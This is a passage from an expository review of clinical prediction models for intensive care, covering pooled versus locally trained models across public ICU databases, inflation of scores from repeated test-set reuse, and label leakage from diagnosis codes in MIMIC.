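The best result for pooled training comes from Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. They used 50,106 stays in 46 of the eICU hospitals. They trained a logistic regression with 82 inputs to predict death in the hospital, using data from half of the hospitals, and tested it on the other half.

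They also tested whether a hospital left out of the pooled training data could do better with a model trained on its own patients. At the largest such hospital, they set aside 500 patients for testing and trained local models on increasing numbers of the others. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.614 for a local model trained on 200 patients and 0.796 for one trained on 2,400. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals.

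This comparison put the local models at a disadvantage. At eICU's hospital death rate of about 9%, 200 patients include only about 18 deaths, far too few to fit a model with 82 inputs. A local model with ten inputs might have done much better. The pooled model was also trained and tested only on eICU hospitals, which may be unusually similar.

Pooling works less well across countries. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues combined 311,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Amsterdam and Bern databases. They trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours. For each database, they trained a pooled model on the other three and compared it with a model trained on local patients. The table shows how much lower the pooled model's AUROC was than the local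 model's, for one of the three types of network they tried. The last column gives the average drop for models trained on just one of the other databases.

| Outcome | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | MIMIC-IV | Average, pooled | Average, one database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Kidney injury | 0.029 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
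| Sepsis | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.091 |

The pooled models scored below the local ones in all 12 comparisons, though two of the gaps in Amsterdam are small enough to be due to chance. Pooling still cut the average loss by about 40% for kidney injury, by nearly half for death and by 70% for sepsis. The pooled models often overestimated risk, so a hospital would have had to recalibrate them.

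The large loss for kidney injury in Bern may be partly due to differences in record-keeping. Low urine output is one of the signs that define kidney injury. The Bern database records urine output as a rate, while in the other three databases, researchers have to calculate the rate from recorded amounts.

The same results are surprisingly favourable to MIMIC. In the other three databases, a model trained on MIMIC alone lost about as much as the pooled model for death (0.036 against 0.038) and less for kidney injury (0.050 against 0.081). It lost more only for sepsis (0.053 against 0.027). Adding two more databases to MIMIC therefore didn't reliably help. Pooling may be useful mainly because it protects a hospital from relying on a single bad source. A kidney injury model trained only in Bern lost 0.235 in both American databases, and a hospital with no data of its own could not have predicted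 that.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also trained models on all four databases together, including patients from the test hospital. These models predicted death and kidney injury about as well as models trained only on local patients. They predicted sepsis better, with the largest gain in Amsterdam, where the AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.808. Amsterdam had only 764 sepsis cases, which is probably why adding patients from other hospitals helped.

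Five training methods that push a model towards patterns shared by several hospitals did not consistently beat ordinary training. One of them raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but made the model worse in the other three databases.

A model trained on pooled data can also perform worse than one trained only on local data. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that predicts septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Three of them had helped to build the network on MIMIC-III in 2019. The team trained versions on MIMIC-III, on the Amsterdam database and on both.

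| Training data | AUROC on MIMIC-III | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| The same hospital | 0.83 | 0.885 |
| Both hospitals | 0.746 | 0.844 |
| The other hospital only | 0.595 | 0.765 |

Models trained on data from both hospitals did much better than those trained only on the other hospital's data, but worse than those trained only on data from the hospital where they were tested. The 0.83 comes from the 2019 study, so differences in data preparation may explain part of the gap on MIMIC-III, and the gap in Amsterdam could be due to chance. But the two sets of records are poorly matched. Blood urea, which rises when the kidneys fail, is missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of MIMIC-III. The Amsterdam database also gives ages only in bands, to protect privacy.

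### Testing on several hospitals

A model that performs well on average across many hospitals can still fail badly at some of them. When Johnson and colleagues tested their pooled model within the training hospitals, it had an AUROC of 0.854 and predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths. At individual hospitals it had not been trained on, its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and between 56 and 143 deaths occurred for every 100 it predicted. Part of this spread is chance, because a hospital with 500 stays has only about 45 deaths, too few to measure an AUROC precisely.

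Merging patients from different hospitals into one test set can be misleading. When Tan and colleagues did this, the model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.860, higher than its score in either hospital separately. This is probably because septic shock was far more common in the MIMIC-III data from Boston, where 8.82% of the hourly cases were positive, compared with 0.55% in Amsterdam. On these figures, a score based only on the hospital, high for every Boston patient and low for every Amsterdam patient, would have an AUROC of about 0.75. A model can score higher on a merged test set by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help doctors in either place.

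Tests across hospitals more often give lower scores. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a meta-analysis of models that predict death in intensive care, found higher AUROCs in studies of one hospital than in studies of several. It attributes this partly to single hospitals having more uniform patients and routines.

Testing in many hospitals is most useful when researchers report each hospital's results separately. The next hospital can then use the range to see how bad its own result could be, but not to predict that result.

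### Retraining where the model will be used

Two Dutch studies evaluated Pacmed Critical, a commercial product, at new hospitals. It estimates the risk that a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within seven days, to help doctors decide when a discharge is safe. Its makers built it on data from Amsterdam University Medical Center, where it had an AUROC of 0.78, and it is certified for sale in Europe.

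de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it in Leiden, at another Dutch academic hospital with similar patients. Its AUROC there was 0.72. They then retrained it on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on patients from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC rose to 0.79, and adding two more years of training data brought no further gain. They couldn't tell exactly which difference between two such similar hospitals had caused the original loss.

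Retraining took a lot of work. The hospitals used different record systems, so the team had to match the inputs one by one, drop those with poor data in Leiden and add some that only Leiden recorded well. They had 10,052 admissions to work with. The retrained model still seemed weak for some patients, with an AUROC of 0.62 in internal medicine, though that group was too small for a precise estimate.

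Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tried to avoid this work with a pooled model. They trained it on data from two large teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam, and tested it on patients at Amsterdam University Medical Center, an academic hospital. Its AUROC was 0.711, only slightly better than the 0.705 and 0.697 of models trained on each teaching hospital separately. The academic hospital's own model scored 0.765. Several of the researchers work at the academic hospital, which is entitled to royalties from Pacmed.

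Most of the pooled model's shortfall came from its treatment of one group of patients.

| Patients at the academic hospital | Returned or died | Risk predicted by local model | Risk predicted by pooled model | AUROC, local | AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| All others | 9.2% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 0.681 | 0.666 |
| Everyone | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 0.765 | 0.711 |

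Within each group, the pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local one. But its predicted risk for heart surgery patients was about three times too high, so it ranked many of them above sicker patients from other specialties. Maasstad does no heart surgery, and OLVG mostly uses less invasive techniques than the academic hospital. Lowering the predicted risks for this group would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, with far less data and effort than retraining. The hospital would have to check each group separately to find the problem.

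A small unit may have too few patients to retrain a model. Dam and colleagues calculated that a model with their 52 inputs needs between 7,300 and 8,800 patients. Maasstad's 20-bed unit took almost 15 years to supply 10,092 patients, so it would need 11 to 13 years to collect enough. Simple recalibration and models with fewer inputs require fewer patients. Neither Dutch study reports how much money or staff time local retraining takes, although Dam and colleagues call it time-consuming and costly.

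The choice of outcome may explain why pooling worked better than local training in the eICU study but worse in the Netherlands, since returns to intensive care probably depend more on local decisions than deaths do. A study of hospitalised children fits this explanation, because where a child receives care depends partly on free beds and available nurses. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models, built on data from many hospitals, that predict whether a child will need intensive care. These models did much worse in one hospital than in their original test, but models the researchers built there by the same method did very well.

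### The other databases

*Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022) found only four free databases for adult intensive care. A fifth, from Salzburg, followed in 2023. The figures for MIMIC-IV are from an early version.

| Database | Hospitals | Years | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 2008–2019 | 50,048 | 14.8% |
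| eICU | 208 | 2014–2015 | 139,367 | 9.0% |
| Amsterdam | 1 | 2003–2016 | 20,109 | 13.3% |
| Bern | 1 | 2005–2016 | 33,905 (admissions) | Not reported |
| Salzburg | 1 | 2013–2021 | 21,583 | 7.9% |

The patients differ greatly between databases. In Amsterdam 83% were on a ventilator, compared with 21% in eICU. The level of detail also differs. MIMIC-IV has about one heart rate reading an hour, while Amsterdam has 17 and Bern has 32. Amsterdam and Bern lack patients' medical histories. All five databases come from rich Western countries, so a model that did well on all of them would still be untested in most of the world.

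In *Harnessing Big Data in Critical Care*, Rodemund, Wernly and colleagues (2024) write that they created the Salzburg database partly because researchers kept reusing the same data. It records vital signs about once a minute. Its patients are mostly surgical because it leaves out the hospital's internal medicine unit, whose record system was incompatible. The hospital department that runs the database has guaranteed its funding until 2028.

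Recent releases have done more to make existing data easier to use than to add data from more hospitals. PhysioNet's *WFDB Python package version 5.0.0* (2026) reads MIMIC-IV's monitor signals faster, and another package from the same month downloads and previews tables. The site's announcements for 2025 and 2026, which don't cover every release, also include voice recordings and sleep studies, but no new database for adult intensive care.

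Common formats save researchers from preparing each database from scratch. MIMIC-III alone has 26 tables, according to *ricu*. The paper describes software that loads several intensive care databases with the same commands and gives heart rate the same name and unit whichever hospital it comes from. Rockenschaub and colleagues used this software for their comparison. The Medical Event Data Standard goes further and stores any patient's record as a sequence of timed events. In September 2025, PhysioNet published a small sample of MIMIC-IV in that format.

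A shared data format can't supply what a hospital never recorded, or make two hospitals measure things the same way. The Bern database has no results from tests for bacteria, so Rockenschaub and colleagues had to define sepsis there by antibiotics alone. Dam and colleagues found that one hospital measured a heart enzyme by its mass and another by its activity. The researchers could therefore use only whether a doctor had ordered the test, which also depends on local habit.

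### Why two databases can be too few

Sauer and colleagues advise researchers to use at least two databases. The easiest pair is MIMIC and eICU, and more than a third of the externally validated studies in the review by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues used only these two. If journals required two databases, many groups would probably choose this pair, and the field would then favour methods that suit the American records in them.

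The four-database comparison found a failure that such a standard would miss. For kidney injury, models lost only about 0.03 when they moved between MIMIC and eICU in either direction, but the same models lost almost 0.12 in Bern. A researcher who had only the two American databases would have concluded that the models transferred well. With repeated use, eICU would also stop being an independent check, because researchers would learn which choices score well on it.

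### Who pays for the data, and who can get them

PhysioNet hosts four of the five databases, and a Dutch archive provides the fifth, Amsterdam's. Using more databases therefore does little to reduce the field's dependence on one small American group.

That group relies mainly on the US government. PhysioNet names two institutes of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NIH director's office as its current funders. One NIH grant, *Research Resource for Complex Physiologic Signals*, gave Beth Israel Deaconess $652,827 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a copy of the grant record. NIH's *ODSS-NIBIB Collaboration 2025* (2025) lists a further $250,000 to help the site keep up with demand. *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models* (Clifford, 2026) acknowledges that companies such as Google and Amazon Web Services have helped pay for the yearly competitions. These sums are not a full budget,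 but they are small for a service that supports thousands of papers. In October 2026, a few months after warning of delays in approving new users, PhysioNet reported that growing demand was slowing the site down.

US security rules now probably restrict who can use MIMIC. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data, including health data, to six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. In July 2025, PhysioNet announced in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* that it blocks "certain controlled-access datasets" for people who connect from those countries or belong to institutions there. The notice doesn't name the datasets, but MIMIC is probably one of them, since it holds American health records under controlled access. NIH imposed a similar ban on its own repositories and ended projects already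 under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

If the block covers MIMIC, it affects the largest group of users, since China accounted for more than half of the studies that Kallout and colleagues counted. It would also weaken the argument that an open database lets anyone check a result, because researchers in China could no longer rerun their own or each other's analyses.

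Paper counts don't yet show an effect from the block. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* covers papers from nine health data sources, including MIMIC. China's share of these papers rose from 27% in 2022 to 45% in 2025. But work on many of the 2025 papers must have started before the block, and some of the nine sources are not American.

The restrictions could eventually lead to new databases. Yicai Global's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* reports that some Chinese cancer doctors had been calling for national databases for years because they expected to lose access. It also describes Chinese data as scattered among hospitals that have no way to share them. A large, open Chinese intensive care database would broaden the evidence more than another from a Western academic hospital, if researchers elsewhere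 could use it.

### A comparison that would decide the matter

The existing studies don't settle the choice between pooled training and local testing. The eICU study covered many hospitals, but only one outcome and one simple type of model. The Dutch pooled model was trained on data from only two hospitals.

A better comparison would include at least 50 hospitals, many of them small, with the same inputs and definitions in each. For each hospital in turn, researchers would train a model on pooled data from all the others, then compare four options: using that model unchanged, recalibrating it on local patients, training it further on local patients, and building a new model from local patients alone. Repeating this with 200, 1,000 and 5,000 local patients would show how large a hospital has to be to benefit from each option. The researchers would test every version on patients admitted later,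 report calibration and false alarms for each hospital and each major group of patients, and record the staff hours each version required.

If the unchanged pooled model performed nearly as well as the best option in almost every hospital, few hospitals would need to retrain it. If it failed in some, the need for local testing would depend on whether those hospitals could be identified beforehand, for example by their size or whether they do heart surgery. If they couldn't, every hospital would need its own test, however many databases went into the model.

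Finding out whether local testing helps patients would take a randomised trial. One group of hospitals would switch on a pooled model as delivered, with independent monitors who could stop its use. The other group would first run the model without showing clinicians its predictions, adjust it, and reject it if it still performed badly. The trial would compare deaths, returns to intensive care and false alarms between the two groups, including hospitals that rejected the model. Excluding those hospitals would make local testing look better than it is, because the local testing group would then contain only hospitals where the model worked.

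## Does repeated testing on the same data inflate results?

Some MIMIC scores may overstate how well models perform, even in Boston, where the data come from. Harutyunyan and colleagues fixed one test set for their MIMIC-III benchmark, and research groups have been measuring models on it since 2017. *Test-set reuse* occurs when researchers repeatedly measure models on the same test set and use earlier scores to choose later models. If they keep the models that happen to suit those patients, the scores will rise without the models getting any better. This is still a concern because researchers continue to use the benchmark. *OC-Distill* (2026) takes its patient data from the benchmark, and *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) uses all four of the benchmark's tasks.

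### How a test set loses its independence

A new test set gives a fair estimate because nobody has used its patients to build or choose a model. Researchers can lose that protection without breaking any rule:

1. A team measures several models on the test set. Each score is the model's true performance plus some luck, because a few thousand patients never represent all patients exactly.
2. The team publishes the model with the best score, which has probably had good luck as well as good performance.
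3. Other teams copy the choices that seemed to work, try variations and test them on the same patients. The same luck favours the same choices again.
4. After many rounds, the leading models are partly adapted to the test patients, although nobody ever trained a model on them.

Repeated testing can inflate results even when the models only guess. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, half of whom died, and 100 models each toss a coin for every patient. On average, the best-scoring model will be right about 54% of the time. If a researcher reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will be right for about 60% of the test patients but only half of new ones.

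Test-set reuse differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training patients, and from single-source bias, in which it learns one hospital's practices.

| Problem | Where the score first falls |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training data | On the test set |
| Test-set reuse | On new patients from the same hospital |
| Single-source bias | On patients from other hospitals |

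Even a previously unused test set can be a poor guide to how a model will perform at other hospitals if all its patients come from Boston.

### How large could the effect be?

Suppose that *k* models are equally good and that the luck in their scores is independent and follows a bell curve. On average, the best score then exceeds the models' true performance by no more than this:

expected excess ≤ standard error × √(2 ln *k*)

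The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score, and ln is the natural logarithm. When Röösli and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark's network for predicting death, its AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.842 to 0.879. That interval is 0.037 wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.0094. For 100 models, √(2 ln 100) is 3.03, and the bound is 0.029. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.020 for ten to 0.035 for a thousand.

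An excess of 0.029 would be large on this task, where competing models often differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The bound is this high because the test set is small, with 3,236 stays, of which only about 374 ended in death.

The real excess is probably smaller, because models tested on the same patients partly share their luck. Nearly every model will give a low risk to a patient who seems to be recovering and then dies suddenly. A test set with many such patients lowers all the scores, so no model gains an advantage. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, the bound is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

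*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar the errors of 66 ImageNet models were. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. With the same correlation, the bound for 100 models on the MIMIC-III death task would fall from 0.029 to about 0.018. The correlation for MIMIC models could well be higher, since many are variants of a few types of network and use the same 17 variables. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound would be 0.009.

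However, the formula assumes that researchers chose all the models without looking at earlier scores. Mania and colleagues explain that the possible error then grows in proportion to √(ln *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* is the number of test cases. If researchers do use earlier scores, it can grow as fast as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 100 models to 10,000 raises the error by about 40% at the first rate and tenfold at the second. The vote among coin-tossers is an extreme example of the faster growth, and a team that combines published models and weights them by their test scores is doing a milder version of the same thing.

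### Three years of scores on the benchmark

Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, examined how scores on the benchmark changed over its first three years. About 190 papers had cited the benchmark, but only 19 had tested their models in exactly the same way. Many of the others had changed the patients, the data preparation or the task definition. This left 20 papers to compare, including the original.

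The team could not do the same for a rival MIMIC-III benchmark, which Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*. About 80 papers had cited the benchmark, but it offered six sets of inputs and eight definitions of death prediction, so few papers had used the same combination.

For each of the four tasks, Bellamy and colleagues drew a trend line through the best result from each paper. None of the slopes differed significantly from zero. They also averaged the published scores for common types of model, including the LSTM, the type of neural network used in the original paper.

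| Task | Measure | Logistic regression | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.834 | 0.850 |
| Deterioration | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.898 |
| Identifying 25 conditions | AUROC, averaged over conditions | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| Length of stay | Kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.385 | 0.439 |

The networks were significantly better at predicting deterioration and identifying conditions, but not at the other two tasks. The paper's introduction makes a slightly stronger claim, that deep learning does no better than traditional methods in most cases.

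The paper also gives two totals for the models it covers, 178 in the introduction and 210 in the results section. The second is probably right, because it matches the results section's breakdown of 172 models trained on the benchmark's standard data, 18 that used more of MIMIC and 20 that used outside data. The trend lines don't depend on the total, because they use only the best model from each paper.

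A more serious weakness is that a small improvement could easily be missed with so few papers. Only 13 of the 19 later papers tried to predict death, and only three tried to predict length of stay. Comparing averages from different papers is also less sensitive than comparing models on the same patients, as Harutyunyan and colleagues did. They found that three of their six networks were significantly better than logistic regression at predicting death.

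The flat trend is weak evidence that reusing the test set has not inflated results. If teams had been tuning their models heavily to it, the best scores should have risen even without real progress. But some teams were trying to make models easier to interpret or to estimate the models' uncertainty, so they had less reason to pursue a higher score.

### A ceiling, a poor task or weak methods?

Bellamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the lack of progress. One is that the models may already have been close to the best performance the data allow. Researchers can roughly estimate this limit for medical images by asking doctors to do the same task, but they have no comparable standard for predicting death from a table of measurements.

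The choice of task may also be at fault. Bellamy and colleagues point out that death in intensive care depends partly on discretionary factors, such as the biases of doctors, patients and families. In their example, a homeless person without social support and a grandparent with a family may have different chances of dying there with the same condition. Even a better method can't predict such differences from blood pressure and temperature. The remaining possibility is that the methods were weak and better ones would have found more in the same data.

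More recent scores suggest that the inputs were a large part of the problem. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) predicted death for the 2,448 stays in the benchmark's test set that had usable notes from the first 48 hours. They trained one model on the benchmark's 17 variables and another on the notes, then combined the two.

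| Information used | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 17 variables | 0.855 | 0.485 |
| Notes | 0.876 | 0.526 |
| Both | 0.891 | 0.565 |

With the 17 variables alone, the 2025 model was no better than the benchmark's original network, which had scored 0.862 on the full test set. The 2025 network was small and simple, so this is weak evidence that no method can do better. But adding the notes raised the AUROC by 0.036, and luck in choosing the model is unlikely to explain all of that. The researchers reported test scores for 24 combinations of models, and the bound on inflation from choosing among 24 is about 0.024, even if their errors are independent.

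The notes may help partly because they record what the staff had already concluded, which would limit their value to doctors. "Poor prognosis" was among the phrases that raised the predicted risk.

Purushotham and colleagues found that neural networks did best relative to other methods when given raw measurements over time, which fits the idea that better methods need richer inputs. Bakumenko and colleagues report that published AUROCs for predicting death on MIMIC-III now typically fall between 0.87 and 0.90, although the patients and test sets vary. If a new model beats the original network by 0.01 on the same 17 variables, selection may explain the entire gain. A gain of 0.03 from new information is more believable.

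### What happened when researchers replaced ImageNet's test set

Image-recognition researchers had the same worry. To test it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been competing on both datasets for almost ten years. The team took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images.

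Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the results closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that scored 75% and 80% on the old images would score about 63% and 69% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 6. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 3 points and the oldest method lost more than 12. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most.

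The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues made three new versions of the ImageNet test set, which differed in what share of paid labellers had agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the third.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why even the version meant to match the original was harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by labellers' agreement, but this measure was rough because only about ten people had judged each image. The original creators had already filtered out most of the confusing images, but the new pool was unfiltered, so a highly rated image from the new pool was more likely to be a confusing one that had been rated highly by chance. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained fall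 in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6. Researchers who build a new MIMIC test set by matching patients on a rough severity score could make the same mistake.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rule out every effect of reuse. Reuse could have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

Several things may explain why reuse did so little damage. Mania and colleagues found that similar models make similar errors. Researchers also tend to build only on results that beat the previous best, so they learn less about the test set than you would expect from the number of tests. Mania and colleagues cite work showing that having many categories also limits the damage.

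MIMIC has less of this protection. Its death task has only two categories, and its test set is far smaller than the usual ImageNet test set of 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without allowing for similarity between models, researchers could test about 257,000 independently chosen models on ImageNet and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. On the MIMIC-III death task, the margin of error for a single model is already almost 0.02. The ImageNet models also differed much more in accuracy, from 35% to 83% among the examples that Recht and colleagues list, so chance could not change their order much, whereas it could easily reorder MIMIC models that differ by 0.01.

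Results from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, are mixed. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set, but the final ranking depends on their scores on another, hidden part. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites research that found that the visible scores predicted the final ranking very well, even with thousands of teams. But *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows that the visible and hidden scores differed widely in some competitions.

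### Ways to protect a test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a *reusable holdout*, a test set that researchers can consult many times without spoiling it. Researchers have the training data, but only a computer program can read the test set:

1. A researcher submits a model, and the program calculates its score on both sets.
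2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the test patients.
3. If the scores are further apart than a set threshold, the program returns the test score with some random noise added. Each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget.

The method relies on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect an answer. If no single patient has much influence on the answers, a researcher can't use the answers to tune a model to those particular patients. The protection eventually runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that this number grows with the square of the size of the test set.

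This method can't work on the existing MIMIC-III test set, because every approved user can download the outcomes. It might also work poorly on a new test set with only a few hundred deaths, because the added noise could hide the small differences researchers want to measure.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler method for competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The organisers give a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that this method can allow severe overfitting when the sample is small, so small medical test sets are a problem here too.

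Hiding the test set is better, but researchers still learn something from every score they receive. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. PhysioNet's sepsis competition was much stricter, running each team's chosen entry only once on the hidden hospital's data.

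Researchers who can see the test data can at least count how many times they read it. *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive care patients, numbers its readings of the test data. It discloses two earlier readings of its MIMIC-IV test set, numbered 20 and 21. Readers can use such a record to judge how much selection may have taken place. Most papers report only the final scores, so readers can't tell how many models a team tried.

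### Would the scores hold up on new patients?

No published study seems to have rerun the benchmark's leading models on new patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) comes closest. It used different models but almost the same task, predicting death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike trained the models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients, then tested them, without further tuning, on 21,682 patients admitted to the same hospital in 2013 or later and on 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals.

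| Information used | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| The same, plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| The same, plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The Boston scores are about as high as those on the old benchmark, though none of these patients were in its test set. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a similar result for MIMIC-IV, where a neural network called GRU-D had an AUROC of 0.870 on an ordinary test set and 0.894 and 0.892 on patients from two later periods. Repeated use of the same test set is therefore unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 for predicting death in Boston.

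Pike's results also suggest that single-source bias is a larger problem than repeated testing. The AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 lower in the eICU hospitals than among new patients in Boston, although some of that difference may arise because eICU patients are harder to rank. Information about when and how often staff took measurements improved predictions in Boston but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, which would be expected if this information partly reflects local habits.

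These studies can't show whether reuse has changed the ranking of the benchmark's own models. To find out, researchers would have to test the original networks and the later top-scoring models on the same new patients. The 15,748 patients whom the MIMIC team has held back since 2022 are an obvious choice. Anyone who was also in MIMIC-III would first have to be removed, and only the MIMIC team can do that.

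A fall in the scores would not prove that reuse had inflated them, because care and record-keeping also change over time. Yang and colleagues found that a network's AUROC for predicting a stay of at least three days fell from 0.661 for MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2010 to 0.564 for those from 2017–2019. Comparing early and late models would help separate these effects. Changes at the hospital should affect both similarly, while reuse should mainly have inflated the scores of models that researchers developed after seeing many earlier results. If the late models lost their lead on the new patients, that would be good evidence that the lead came from reuse of the old test set.

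The new test set would need to be large. Pike's later Boston patients include 2,978 deaths, about eight times as many as in the benchmark's test set. With that many deaths, the standard error of an AUROC would be about 0.003 instead of 0.009, which is small enough to tell whether a lead of 0.01 is real.

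## How errors spread, and are caught, when many studies share the same data

Testing a model on new patients from the same hospital can reveal that reusing the test set has inflated its score, but not a mistake that affects old and new patients alike. When hundreds of research groups use the same tables, many can misread a column in the same way, and their papers then seem to confirm one another. This has happened with MIMIC, but open data have also let outsiders repeat the work and find such mistakes.

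### Diagnosis codes that give away the outcome

*Label leakage* occurs when a model's inputs include information that reveals the outcome and would not be available when the prediction is made. In MIMIC it often comes from diagnosis codes, which hospital staff assign for billing after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary patient who arrives with abdominal pain and dies some days later. The table shows this patient's timeline, with invented dates.

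| Time | What the doctors know | Diagnosis codes a model gets from MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Abdominal pain of unknown cause | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest |
| Day 2 | Appendicitis | The same |
| Day 4 | Septic shock | The same |
| Day 6 | Cardiac arrest, then death | The same |

MIMIC lists the diagnosis codes for each admission but doesn't record when each diagnosis was made. A researcher who wants to predict death from the first day's data can easily select that day's blood pressures, because every reading has a time. But if the researcher adds the diagnosis table, a cardiac arrest from later in the stay is treated as first-day data too, and the software gives no error message. The model learns that patients with this code usually die, and it scores well because the test patients' codes also include later diagnoses.

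Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the cardiac arrest code appears in the records of 40 of them and of nine of the 900 survivors. A model that used only this code would have an AUROC of 0.70 on the stored records. On the first day of a real stay, no patient has codes yet, so the model would give everyone the same risk and its AUROC would be 0.5.

To find out how much diagnosis codes reveal, Ramadan and colleagues trained three common types of model to predict death in the hospital from those codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV data on 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more inputs.

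The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. Brain death is a form of death, and doctors often turn to palliative care because they expect the patient to die. The other two models relied heavily on a code for do-not-resuscitate orders.

These AUROCs aren't comparable to the 0.86 on the MIMIC-III benchmark because Ramadan and colleagues included patients from the whole hospital. Only 2% of these patients' admissions ended in death, and ranking patients by risk is easier when many were never in danger. Some of the codes also describe conditions that doctors recognize immediately, such as a ruptured aneurysm on arrival. The team didn't train a model on those codes alone, so the experiment can't separate hindsight from legitimate information.

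Ramadan and colleagues also checked how common the practice is. They searched for prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year and read the first 100. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. With a sample this size, the true share among widely cited papers could be from about 30% to 50%. The result may not apply to rarely cited papers, but researchers are most likely to copy widely cited ones.

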